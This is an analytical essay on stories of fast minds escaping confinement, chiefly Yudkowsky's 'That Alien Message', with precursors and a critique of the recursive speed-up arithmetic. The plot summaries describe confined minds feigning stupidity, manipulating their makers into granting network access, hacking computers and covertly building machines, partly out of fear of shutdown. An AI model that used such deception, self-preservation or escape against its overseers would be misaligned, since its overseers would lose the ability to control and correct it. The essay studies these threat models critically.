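# Stories of superfast minds that deduce physics and escape their simulators

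## What are these stories, and what do they claim?

A small number of science fiction stories and speculative essays are about minds that think much faster than their makers or learn much more from each observation. Usually, the makers keep these minds in a sealed place, often a computer simulation, with a narrow channel to the outside. The minds work out what the outside world is like, sometimes down to its laws of physics, and then outwit their makers, who notice too late or not at all. Some writers on artificial intelligence have used this plot to argue that, if it could happen, people could not safely keep a very capable machine in a box and ask it questions.

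### The two main texts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, wrote both of the texts that readers cite most. On 18 November 1996, at seventeen, he announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human brain. "Singularity" here means the moment when someone creates a mind greater than human, after which the old ways of predicting the future fail. In *Sites*, his message to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

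The essay's best-known argument is that computers doing computer research would shorten the time to each new doubling of their own speed. Yudkowsky had already made this argument on the list by 17 November, a day before the announcement, when the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied to his post in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay for years, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a version from May 2001. The opening lines that the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* may therefore differ from the 1996 wording.

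Yudkowsky did not stand by the essay for long. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he wrote it a few months after he came across the idea of the Singularity in a book by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and that he "got large chunks of it wrong". In 1996 he had been sure that "the Powers", his name for minds far beyond the human, would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. Two years later he still expected ethical Powers, but he no longer thought that their ethics ruled out taking people apart for spare atoms. He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes every version of the essay mentioned here. The essay is best read as a record of how the argument from speed began. He did not identify a fault in the doubling argument itself in either remark, so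 his disavowal does not show whether the arithmetic works.

The disavowal does not cover the short story *That Alien Message*. Yudkowsky published it on 22 May 2008, in a long series of blog posts on science and rationality, and an animated version followed in September 2024. In the story, a human civilisation receives a coded signal, bit by bit, from beings outside its universe and eventually outwits them. The story continues from the previous post in the series, "Einstein's Speed". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost for group discussion, the moral is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in an absolute sense.

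### Three claims

The two texts combine three claims, which are better judged separately because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The speed claim is that a fast mind can do centuries of thinking while minutes pass for its makers. Wall-clock time is time measured by an ordinary clock in the outside world, and subjective time is time measured by how much thinking the fast mind has done. The speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds per wall-clock second. At a factor of one million, a subjective year takes about 32 seconds of wall-clock time and a subjective century about 53 minutes. The speed-up in Yudkowsky's story is much larger, with half a billion years passing inside the simulation during three of the makers' days.

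The inference claim concerns data efficiency, or how much a learner correctly infers from a given amount of observation. Yudkowsky holds that a good enough reasoner could learn a great deal from very few observations. In his most quoted example, a superintelligent reasoner watches an apple fall through a webcam, and by the third frame it is considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though it might still favour Newton's mechanics. The summary in the repost makes a weaker claim, that the reasoner could infer principles "on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames of a picture. Finding the general relativity example absurd is not an argument against this weaker claim.

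The stories claim that a confined mind could use its speed and inference to outwit its makers and escape, by learning how they think and persuading them to give it what it needs.

Yudkowsky distinguishes speed from inference. The narrators of *That Alien Message* remark that their makers were not very smart "even before taking into account their slower rate of time". Most of the story, and all of its stated moral, is about inference. The difference in speed becomes prominent only near the end.

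### Bits, priors and updating

The inference claim depends on a few ideas from probability theory, which a small example can introduce. Suppose a maker hides a token in one of eight drawers and lets the mind in the box ask yes-or-no questions about it.

A bit is the answer to one such question, a single choice between two possibilities. A hypothesis is a proposed account of what the mind observes, and here there are eight, one for each drawer. The prior is the probability the mind gives each hypothesis before it gets any answers. The mind has no reason to prefer one drawer to another, so it gives each 1/8. It asks whether the token is in one of drawers 1 to 4, and the maker truthfully answers yes. This rules out four hypotheses that together held half the probability, so each of the remaining four rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Two more such questions leave one drawer.

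In general, n bits can pick out one hypothesis from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 hypotheses, and thirty for about a billion.

Most observations do not rule anything out so cleanly. Bayesian updating is the rule for the general case. The mind multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and an observation E:

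P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Now suppose the maker tells the truth only three times in four. After the same question and answer of "yes", each of the drawers 1 to 4 gets 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32, and each of the others gets 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 3/16 and 1/16. The mind now favours the first four drawers but can't rule out any of the eight. The one-bit reply gave it only about a fifth of a bit of information about the token. If the maker answers by tossing a coin, every drawer stays at 1/8, however long or cleverly the mind thinks about the reply.

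There is a ceiling on how much a bit can do, and Yudkowsky states it in the story's commentary: nobody can expect one additional bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The word "expect" matters here. Let the maker be truthful again, and let the mind begin by asking whether the token is in drawer 1. A "yes" would eliminate 7/8 of the probability at a stroke. But the mind gives "yes" a chance of only 1/8, and the far likelier "no" eliminates just 1/8. On average the question eliminates

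1/8 × 7/8 + 7/8 × 1/8 = 7/32,

which is less than a quarter. For a question with probability p of a "yes", the average is 2p(1 − p), and this is largest when p is one half, where it equals one half. So a lucky bit can remove more than half, but no way of choosing questions will do so on average.

An ordinary photograph takes up millions of bits. If each bit halved the possibilities, a single picture would be more than enough to pick out one hypothesis from any list a person could write down, which is why the inference claim seems plausible. But the drawers are an easy case, because the mind started with the right answer on its list and knew exactly what the maker would reply under each hypothesis. Someone who meets a new kind of data has to come up with the hypotheses and work out what each predicts, and later bits often repeat information from earlier ones.

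### Why each claim could hold without the others

If the maker in the example takes one minute to answer each question, a mind with a speed-up factor of one million waits almost two subjective years for every reply. It can use that time to find better questions, but it gets no more answers per minute than a slow mind would. Data efficiency is separate from speed. At any speed, a mind that goes through the drawers one at a time may need seven answers, while one that halves the possibilities with each question needs three. A mind that knows where the token is still needs hands to open the drawer, or somebody with hands who is willing to help.

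Vinge gave a blunter example of speed without inference in 1993. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, clearly expecting the answer to be no. Three years later Hanson made the same point to Yudkowsky: "Computer power does not equal smartness." Inference without speed is also possible. A reasoner could draw every available conclusion from three frames of video but take a century of wall-clock time to do it. That would confirm the inference claim, but the reasoner's makers would have plenty of time to react.

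Escape does not strictly require speed or inference, since human prisoners with ordinary minds have talked guards into leaving doors open. Speed and inference also don't guarantee escape, because a mind can't escape through makers who never read its output or never act on it.

The claims are logically separate, but they affect one another. A mind with more subjective time can search through more hypotheses for the same data, so speed can substitute for some of the cleverness that inference requires. The civilisation in *That Alien Message*, for example, has years to analyse each picture. But speed cannot add information that the observations lack.

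### Earlier versions

The closest precursor to Yudkowsky's plot is a paragraph in the paper *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked at home, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that the prisoner, over years of subjective time, could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set him free.

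At a factor of one million, five years of the prisoner's scheming would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge did not say what the advice would be, or why the masters would follow it within any particular time. His prisoner also has the large advantage of being the reader, who already knows how people think and what lies outside the front door, so the passage needs almost no inference to get from speed to escape. In 2008, Yudkowsky added prisoners who have to learn about their makers' world from the signal alone.

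Vinge did not think much of pure speed, which he called "weak superhumanity". He guessed that a mind with only this advantage would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at the speedup he imagined that is still tens of thousands of subjective years. He thought "strong superhumanity" was more important. It would differ from a human mind in more than clock speed, but he admitted that it was hard to say precisely how.

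Fast minds appeared in fiction well before him. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a biochemist named Kidder grows impatient with the slow progress of human invention and creates the Neoterics, tiny intelligent beings that live much faster than humans and pass through many generations in a short time. He keeps them in a sealed environment, sends them orders by teletype, which they come to regard as divine, and kills half of them to establish his authority. They supply the inventions he wants, and when a banker tries to kill him, they put up an impenetrable force field at his request. By the end, their technology is far beyond anything humans have. Sturgeon uses the speed claim in full, but his Neoterics obey Kidder, who has power over them, and never trick him.

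In Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), the fast minds are not confined. The cheela live on the surface of a neutron star, and because their bodies run on nuclear rather than chemical reactions, they live about a million times faster than humans do. A human crew in orbit teaches them at first, but within days the cheela overtake their teachers. They leave encrypted knowledge for humans to unlock as they learn more. The cheela deceive no one, and they have little need to infer much from limited data because the crew sends them its library.

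"Crystal Nights", by the Australian writer Greg Egan, was published in the same year as Yudkowsky's story and moves the captives into a computer. A billionaire, Daniel Cliff, wants to produce artificial intelligence by simulated evolution. An AI researcher he tries to hire refuses because the simulated beings would suffer and die, and he goes ahead without her. His creatures, the Phites, soon reach a human level of technology and, according to the plot summary in *Crystal Nights (short story)*, even develop the quark model of matter. They do not stay under his control, and one reviewer collected in Vector's *BSFA nominee* cheers them on as they "find a third way and forge their own destiny". Egan's main question is what a maker owes the beings he has made, which Yudkowsky says very little about.

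Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) has nearly the same premise as *That Alien Message* but the opposite outcome. Scientists at a secret American research station in the desert study a repeating signal from the stars, carried by neutrinos. They have the recording, a large staff and plenty of time. They use one fragment to make a strange substance, but they never find out what the signal means, and some of them come to doubt that it is a message at all. Lem's narrator, a mathematician, suspects that his colleagues have mostly read their own ideas into it. Several incompatible readings fit the recording, and studying it further does not help the scientists choose between them.

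## What happens in "That Alien Message"?

Like Lem's scientists, Yudkowsky's receive a signal from the stars with no key to it, but they are more talented and their signal is much easier to read. In *That Alien Message*, gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night, some of the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, every 1,005 milliseconds. Although the stars are scattered across the galaxy, the light from each change reaches Earth exactly on schedule. Telescopes in high orbit see the changes slightly out of step, so someone has aimed the sequence at Earth.

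### From flickering stars to a grid

Each star that changes brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256. The stars' positions show no pattern, which leaves a sequence of brights and dims that people can treat as bits. Some respected thinkers warn against calling it a message, because anyone able to make stars flicker could have used "a big flashlight" instead. Nobody answers this objection, but the analysts can look for regularities without knowing who sent the bits or why.

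The analysts first notice repetition. The second 32 bits differ from the first 32 in only 7 places. Two runs of 32 fair coin tosses would differ in about 16 places, and would match this closely about one time in a thousand. The third run of 32 differs from the second in 9 places, 4 of which had also changed between the first and second. Compression would have removed this repetition, so the analysts conclude that the bits are not compressed. They guess that the bits are instructions for decoding a compressed message to follow, but no such message comes. Some eight-bit patterns are more common than others, but only when each run is cut into four equal parts, so each run seems to hold four eight-bit numbers.

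After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the signal starts roughly repeating itself. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the 513th group of 32 bits resembles the 1st. They differ in 6 bits, while the 1st and 2nd groups differ in 7. The same thing would happen if somebody read out a picture row by row, because each cell resembles both the next one along and the one directly below it, which arrives a whole row later. So the analysts infer a grid with 512 cells to a row. Most people now think of a flat picture in four primary colours, sent by beings whose eyes have one more kind of colour receptor than ours.

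They soon have to correct this idea. In an ordinary picture on an even grid, a step sideways covers the same distance as a step down, so neighbouring cells should differ by the same amount on average in both directions. In the signal, they differ less sideways. (The first cell shows the opposite, with 7 changes sideways and 6 downwards, so the analysts need averages over many cells.) They also find an odd but regular way to read eight bits as a whole number between −64 and 191, which makes neighbouring cells as similar as possible. This code also works for bits that arrive later, which is better evidence for it than its fit to the bits they used to choose it. The statisticians then find that the four numbers in a cell affect which cells help to predict which others. The numbers must therefore record something more than the colour of a surface.

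The stars stop flickering after 256 rows. The grid holds 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes about 49 days to arrive at 1.005 seconds per bit.

### Two theories and a test on hidden rows

Years later, two theories are left. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, in the way that a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two, so Yudkowsky writes "3+2". The other theory is that the grid is the starting position of a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, and that the message will appear when somebody runs the right rule. People devise rules that behave in interesting ways, but the largest computers have produced nothing readable from them.

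Readers can check the physicists' reasoning as far as the grid, but Yudkowsky does not show how they get from the difference between sideways and downward steps to a five-dimensional (3+2) space. He covers this step, the biggest in the first half of the story, with "Years pass." One possible connection is that one axis of the picture flattens three dimensions and the other flattens two.

The civilisation has a good way to test theories. Every now and then, someone finds a group of brilliant students who have never looked at the signal and shows them only the first 32 rows, about 524,000 bits. The students form their own theories and use them to predict the other 224 rows, about 3.7 million bits.

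The test guards against overfitting. A theory with enough adjustable parts can match any data its inventor has already seen, even if it captures no real regularity. The students can't adjust their theories to rows they haven't seen, so a good prediction is evidence that a theory does capture one. New groups independently arrive at the same two theories and never find a better one. Other people have built complicated models that fit the whole grid closely, but everyone regards these as probably worthless.

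But the hidden rows come from the same picture as the visible ones, and two very different theories both predict them well. The scientists cannot choose between the theories until the stars flicker again, ten years after the first grid.

### What the later grids add

The first 128 bits of the second grid, four cells that take a little over two minutes to arrive, are enough to decide between the cellular automata and the 3+2 theory. A cellular automaton rule determines exactly what each cell should do next, so a few wrong cells are enough to reject it, and none of the leading rules produces anything like the new grid. The 3+2 theory can explain the new cells as the same objects after a small movement. Four cells are little evidence for such an ambitious theory, but the rest of the grid soon follows.

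Physicists now look for equations of motion. One group isolates itself, looks at only the first 32 rows of the second grid and writes equations that its members find elegant. These equations predict the other 224 rows well and become the favourites, but they need "a major modification" when the third grid arrives.

To see why, suppose an object is at position 0 in the first grid and position 1 in the second. It has moved 1 unit, but nobody can tell from two positions whether it is speeding up. If it is at position 4 in the third grid, it moved 1 unit and then 3, so its speed rose by 2 units per interval. This is a second derivative, the rate at which a rate of change is changing. If it is at position 9 in the fourth grid, it has moved another 5 units, which is again a rise of 2, so the scientists learn nothing new. In the story, too, the fourth grid adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh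 look almost exactly as expected.

The favourite equations had passed the test on hidden rows but still needed a major revision. All the rows of the second grid show the same moment, so the physicists could not have detected the acceleration by predicting more of them. The equations also "don't seem to be enough to make a universe", and the physics of the senders' world is still not fully known thousands of years later. Yudkowsky's scientists therefore learn how the visible objects move from the first few grids, but not a complete physics, which is a more modest claim than readers may remember.

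### Humanity is the mind in the box

Millennia later, people can see that the film shows beings with tentacles moving objects around and making signs, in an attempt to teach their audience the word "rock". The humans infer that the senders have greatly underestimated them and are probably not very bright. This worries them, since the senders can also alter the stars. Evolutionary psychologists argue that the senders probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content, because this is the most likely way for creatures so stupid to have built a technological civilisation. This argument is much weaker than the inferences about the grid, because it starts from a guess about the senders' intelligence and Yudkowsky never has the psychologists make a prediction that could fail.

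The humans also become reasonably sure that their universe is a simulation running on one of the senders' computers, which makes the humans the confined minds and the tentacled senders their makers. They decide to pretend to be stupid, and not to search for bugs in the simulation in case they accidentally shut themselves down. A million years pass before the makers show them how to reply.

By then most of humanity is in frozen storage, and a crew of nine cloned geniuses runs the Earth. About a hundred million people pass through these nine posts, which gives each of them about 45 years if the crew serves for the whole half a billion years of the story. The humans learn the makers' psychology by talking to them and persuade them to connect the simulation to their equivalent of the Internet. Yudkowsky gives none of the humans' arguments and says only that the task is "not difficult in an absolute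 sense". Once connected, the humans break into other computers, read the makers' science and use an unwitting helper to get microscopic machines built outside, all without the makers suspecting anything.

### How the two clocks compare

Half a billion years is about 1.8 × 10¹¹ days, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ times the makers' three days, and this ratio is the speed-up factor. Yudkowsky gives the length of most stages on only one clock, and this factor converts it to the other.

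| Stage | Time for the humans | Time for the makers |
|---|---|---|
| One grid arrives | 49 days | 70 millionths of a second |
| Gap between grids | 10 years | 5 thousandths of a second |
| First grid to fourth grid | 30 years | 16 thousandths of a second |
| Wait before humans can reply | 1 million years | just under 9 minutes |
| Learning the makers' psychology and getting a connection | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
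| Working out the makers' network | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Whole story | 500 million years | 3 days |

The makers send one grid every 5 thousandths of a second, which is nearly 200 frames, or about 800 million bits, per second. To them this is ordinary video, but to the humans it seems painfully slow. By the makers' clock, the humans work out the laws of motion in much less time than a person takes to blink.

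In the table, the waiting, the persuasion and the study of the network take about 44 minutes of the makers' time, or 1% of the three days. Nearly all of the half a billion years therefore passes after the humans get onto the network, while they wait for slow laboratories and a slow postal service to do what they have asked.

In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader thought the numbers undermined the moral. The humans learn the laws of motion from about three frames, then learn little more than the word "rock" from the next hundred thousand, which come to more than 50 gigabytes. I don't think this refutes Yudkowsky's point about the early frames, but it shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a watcher can learn. Film that reveals a lot about motion may contain very little about its makers' language or plans.

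### The moral

Yudkowsky stops the story after the seventh grid to state its moral, that even Einstein fell enormously short of "making efficient use of sensory data". In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he had argued that Einstein arrived at general relativity with almost no new data about gravity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used this only as a final check. Einstein instead worked out what other laws of physics had in common and searched for a law of gravity of the same kind. Yudkowsky still counts this as learning from data, since Einstein was making better use of observations that physicists already had. The story is meant to show that a mind could use data far more efficiently than even Einstein did.

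He then answers the objection that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees, but says the limit need not be low. He compares it to the limit on a supernova's power, which is still far too high for a flame-retardant suit to offer any protection. His fictional physicists do not come near the limit set by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis. He would bet that no mind will ever come close to using its data efficiently, though "not at very extreme odds".

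This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the mere existence of a limit. It does not show how much better than Einstein a real reasoner could be, and neither does the story, because Yudkowsky decided what the grids contained and which guesses were right. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), published the next day, he says the inferences were the ones that occurred to him when he first sat down to the problem, and that he wrote the story as he went along. He wants readers to conclude that a better mind would find many more. But nobody had a real grid of four million bits to decode, so the story does not test whether even these inferences would work.

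In the same essay, he explains why he wrote about a civilisation of Einsteins rather than a machine watching a falling apple through a webcam. He thought readers would imagine the machine as a "ghost in a box" and assume it could not interpret a picture because nobody had told it how. If the minds in the box were human, he thought, readers would ask themselves what they could work out from a grid of bits.

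### What Yudkowsky grants his humans

The humans get very good data. No bit is missing or wrong, and each arrives on time. The pictures come uncompressed, in order and at regular intervals. The careful thinkers in the story wonder why the senders did not send a DVD. A DVD would have been much harder to read, because compression removes the repetition that the analysts used to find the grid. The objects in the pictures also obey laws simple enough for physicists to guess.

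The humans also already have a science of their own. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians would have invented calculus and projections even if they had never seen an accelerating ball or a picture of a solid object. This seems plausible for people who live in some physical world and can draw on centuries of mathematics.

The makers carelessly show film to minds whose abilities they have not measured, teach them to reply and then connect them to a network. The difference in speed excuses some of this, since no maker could have noticed a scientific revolution that took 16 thousandths of a second. But the makers choose to open the connection, and they could have waited a month first. An odd exception to their carelessness is that the hardware melts whenever humans try to build a powerful AI, and the same thing later happens to their nanotechnology. Yudkowsky says that he needed this to keep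 ordinary people in the story. Taken literally, it means that something in the simulation already destroys dangerous machines but doesn't act against dangerous people.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the humans will stay patient and united for half a billion years. No faction gives the secret away, gets bored or looks for bugs in the simulation. One reader called the agreement not to look for bugs an "Unworkable unanimous strategy", which seems right given human history.

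To build their machines, the humans rely on the makers' experiments as well as what they saw in the grids. Once they are on the network, they read a few of the makers' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the makers did. At a bit a second, a one-megabyte paper would take about three months to arrive, but the humans have millions of years to spare. They also need the makers' chemistry to be simple enough for them to calculate. They believe that the makers' universe allows much more powerful computers than their own, yet they take about a century to work out how the makers' equivalent of proteins folds. A reader objected that people in a universe with less computing power could not do this. Another replied that the proteins might not make use of the extra power. That is possible, but then the humans' success would depend on another piece of luck.

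### What the 2024 animation changed

Rational Animations released an animated version, *That Alien Message The Animation*, on YouTube on 7 September 2024. Arthur Frost wrote the script, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Frost kept the grids and the two theories but changed the time-scale, the humans' motive and the emphasis.

In the film the humans work for a million years, which is "barely three hours" for the makers, and receive the equivalent of 167 minutes of video. These figures are consistent if the makers record ten frames a second. At one frame every ten years, the humans would receive 100,000 frames in a million years, which is 10,000 seconds of video, or 167 minutes. The speed-up factor would be about 3 × 10⁹, roughly a twentieth of the original. The makers also teach the humans to reply after about three thousand years instead of a million. Frost kept the three days but moved them to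 the end, when the proteins are made, and he describes them as "lifetimes" for the humans. At the film's rate, three days would be about 26 million years for the humans.

The original never quite explains why the humans want to get out. In the film, they begin their conspiracy because they fear the makers will switch off the simulation. Frost also makes explicit Yudkowsky's assumption that the scientists expect the laws behind the grids to be simple.

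However, he makes the inference sound more complete than it was. His narrator says that the scientists got "practically the entire physics of another universe from four images", but later admits that they still do not fully understand that universe. He also says that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, whereas Yudkowsky said only that nobody can expect it to do more than that.

Frost left out the falling apple and the complaint about Einstein's inefficiency. The film uses Einstein mainly as an example of a physicist whose theory came years before the observation that confirmed it. A catalogue entry for the film, *That Alien Message*, says the story illustrates the strategic advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. Yudkowsky's original is mainly about the use of evidence, but people who know only the film will think the story is mainly about escape.

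## What does the speed-up arithmetic show?

In "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky simply gives his humans a speed-up factor of about 6 × 10¹⁰. Twelve years earlier, in "Staring into the Singularity", he had argued that enormous factors could arise once machines did the research that makes machines faster. The argument is a few lines long and its arithmetic is correct. Whether it applies to real machines depends mostly on the premise that all of the research speeds up when the researchers do.

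### The doubling series

Yudkowsky reaches this premise in three steps, which Papworth copied from the opening of the essay. He observes that computing speed doubles every two years, restates this as two years of work, and then restates it again as two subjective years of work. The first statement is a loose form of Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years. (Strictly, the law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and more transistors do not automatically make a faster computer.)

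Past records fit all three statements, because human engineers have always thought at human speed and two years of their work have always taken two calendar years. Yudkowsky (2008) acknowledged this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a follow-up blog post. He said he preferred the subjective version because research is caused by researchers working, not by the Earth going round the Sun. The statements' predictions differ only when the engineers themselves run on computers.

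Suppose a team of AIs matches human engineers in year 0 and runs at human speed. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and they move onto the new machines. Their next two subjective years of work take one year by the wall clock, the next two take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Each term is half the one before it, so if the total is T, the terms after the first add up to T/2. That means T = 2 + T/2, which gives T = 4. The nth doubling comes at 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, so any finite number of doublings fits before year 4. Yudkowsky ends the series with the word "Singularity".

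*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) credits this argument to an earlier source, a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, the AI researcher after whom Solomonoff induction is named. Solomonoff used the term "infinity point" for the moment when the series runs out.

The tenth doubling in the series takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which the team has to design, build and test a new generation of chips and move onto them. Neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky believes that speed would really become infinite. The equations stop describing anything at the point where they give an infinity. Chalmers points out that known physics rules out infinite speed, and that a finite supply of energy would prevent it even in a classical universe. He claims that machines might reach the limits of what is physically possible, and that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

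### The date of 2021

In Papworth's copy of the essay, Yudkowsky uses the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power to calculate that "the numbers match in: 2021". Chalmers reports this as a prediction of a singularity by 2021. Read literally, 2021 is the year when a computer would equal a brain in raw power, so the series would begin then and run out in 2025. Both years have passed without infinitely fast computers. Yudkowsky revised the essay several times, so he may have added the date after 1996.

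The wrong date is evidence against the method used to compute it, but much weaker evidence against the doubling argument. The series starts when AIs can do an engineer's whole job, and a computer with the power of a brain can't do that job until somebody has written the software. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest obstacle to human-level AI, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. Yudkowsky had come round to much the same view by 2008, when he called Moore's law "a red herring" and said that nobody could use it to forecast the arrival of AI.

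### Upgrading without waiting

The series makes the team wait for a full doubling before it gets any benefit. If the engineers instead move onto slightly faster machines as soon as they have made them, the infinity arrives sooner. Let S be the speed-up factor, t the time in wall-clock years and τ the time in subjective years. The premise is that S grows by a constant proportion in each subjective year:

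dS/dτ = (ln 2 / 2) S

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and the constant is chosen so that S doubles in two subjective years. A wall-clock year contains S subjective years, so dτ/dt = S. Multiplying the two rates gives

dS/dt = (ln 2 / 2) S²

and if S is 1 at the start, the solution is

S = 1 / (1 − (ln 2 / 2) t).

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero, and S becomes infinite, when t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

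The answers of 4 years and 2.9 years come from the same premise and differ only in how often the team upgrades. In the stepwise version, the engineers work at human speed for the whole of the first two years. In the continuous version, they speed up gradually as they work, so they finish the same two subjective years of work in 1.44 years. In both versions, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so the totals have the same ratio as the times for the first doubling. A team that upgrades twice per doubling takes 3.4 years. The stepwise version is probably more realistic, because real chips arrive in generations that each need new equipment.

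Speed becomes infinite at a finite date because the equation squares S. With a plain S on the right-hand side, speed would grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and remaining finite at every date. With S², each doubling takes less time than the last, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. One factor of S comes from the engineers' own speed and the other from the assumption that research *multiplies* the speed of computers. If every two subjective years of work instead *added* a fixed amount equal to the starting speed, the equation would be dS/dt = S/2, and speed would double every 1.4 years without ever becoming infinite. It would take 28 years to increase by a factor of one million.

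### The view from inside

By their own clock, the AIs in this story would see computers double in speed every two years, as human engineers did, so they would not experience an explosion. Twenty doublings, which multiply speed by about a million, would take them 40 subjective years, the length of a career. Yudkowsky imagines a whole society living on its own chips and says a citizen would hardly notice an upgrade, except that the planets would "slow down again in the sky".

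People outside see the same 40 years pass in four, at a very uneven rate. For the first two years nothing unusual happens. By three and a half years the machines are eight times as fast, which is impressive but manageable. In the last day and a half, the factor climbs from about a thousand to a million. An outsider who plans to step in when the trend looks alarming may be too late.

### When part of the work does not speed up

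Now suppose that 0.2 years of each doubling is spent making and testing chips, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten this time. The other 1.8 years of the first doubling is thinking time, which halves with each doubling as before. The first doubling still takes 2 years. The second takes 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 years, the third 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 years and the fourth 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425 years.

| Doublings | Speed-up factor | Year, if all work speeds up | Year, if 0.2 years per doubling is fixed |
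|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 4.175 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 3.996 | 5.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million | two minutes before year 4 | 7.6 |

At year 4, when the original series ends, speed is 8 times its starting value. It never becomes infinite, because every doubling takes at least 0.2 years, so infinitely many would take forever. Any fixed part, even one second, keeps the speed finite.

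But a factor of one million still arrives after 7.6 years, compared with 40 years under ordinary Moore's law. Critics can easily be right about infinity and still be wrong about how soon very fast machines arrive, which is what matters to the people who will live alongside them. The size of the fixed part matters far more than its existence. If half of the original two years is fixed, the millionfold factor takes 22 years, and research never exceeds twice its initial speed.

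The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general version of this objection in a working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same rule applies to the table. Thinking takes up nine-tenths of the original 2 years per doubling, so faster thinking can cut that time only towards 0.2 years, a tenfold gain. However, this limits the pace of research, not the speed of the resulting computers, which keeps doubling five times a year until some other limit stops it.

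For the sped-up engineers, the fixed part of each doubling becomes an increasingly long wait. At a factor of 1,000, a delay of 0.2 years lasts 200 subjective years. At a factor of one million, it lasts 200,000, while the thinking for the next doubling still takes less than two. The engineers would have good reason to spend this time finding quicker ways to build and test chips. If they cut the fixed part by only a tenth with each doubling, their speed would again become infinite after 5.6 years. But this holds only if the cuts never stop. By the fiftieth doubling, the team would have to make and test a new generation of chips in about ten hours, and later generations would have to be faster still. Heating, etching and moving matter takes some minimum time, and the fixed part cannot fall below it.

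Yudkowsky was aware of the premise by 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he supposes that robotics gives his fast researchers fast sensors and fast manipulators, and he says that if these are the limiting resource, the equation should use their rate of improvement. He also supposes that everybody else on the planet, including the people who buy the chips and pay for the factories, runs on the chips too. The lines from the 1996 essay do not mention customers, but an AI team that designed a new chip every day and a half would soon have trouble paying for its factories if its buyers budgeted only once a year.

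He also describes a kind of obstacle that does shrink. Suppose that chips would stagnate in our world from 2020 to 2030, until a hard-won breakthrough. If researchers could get past the obstacle only by thinking and experimenting, and all of that ran a thousand times faster, the stagnation would last less than four days by the wall clock. To answer the speed argument, a critic therefore has to show that a field has bottlenecks caused by something other than researchers' time.

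### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers already use the computers they help to improve. If this counted as the feedback in the doubling argument, Moore's law should have been speeding up for decades. A participant in a 1998 exchange, reprinted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, objected similarly to the idea that faster computers would speed up progress. The participant argued that the world's rate of progress had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century earlier, while the processors involved, human brains, got no faster. Since then, processors had become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of progress. The reply was that many things affect progress, and that simulation might start to matter only once computers passed some threshold.

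Ten years later, Yudkowsky accepted that the existing feedback was weak. He compared it to buying one bond and spending the interest, which raises income once, whereas reinvesting the interest makes it grow exponentially. To test which kind of feedback a process has, he proposed giving it a sudden push and seeing whether it speeds up. He imagined Intel's engineers having only computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could learn nothing about the design. He guessed that either change would move the time between doublings from 18 months to 17 or 19, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. He then considered researchers who are themselves software. Chips from six doublings ahead would make their society grow 64 times faster by the wall clock.

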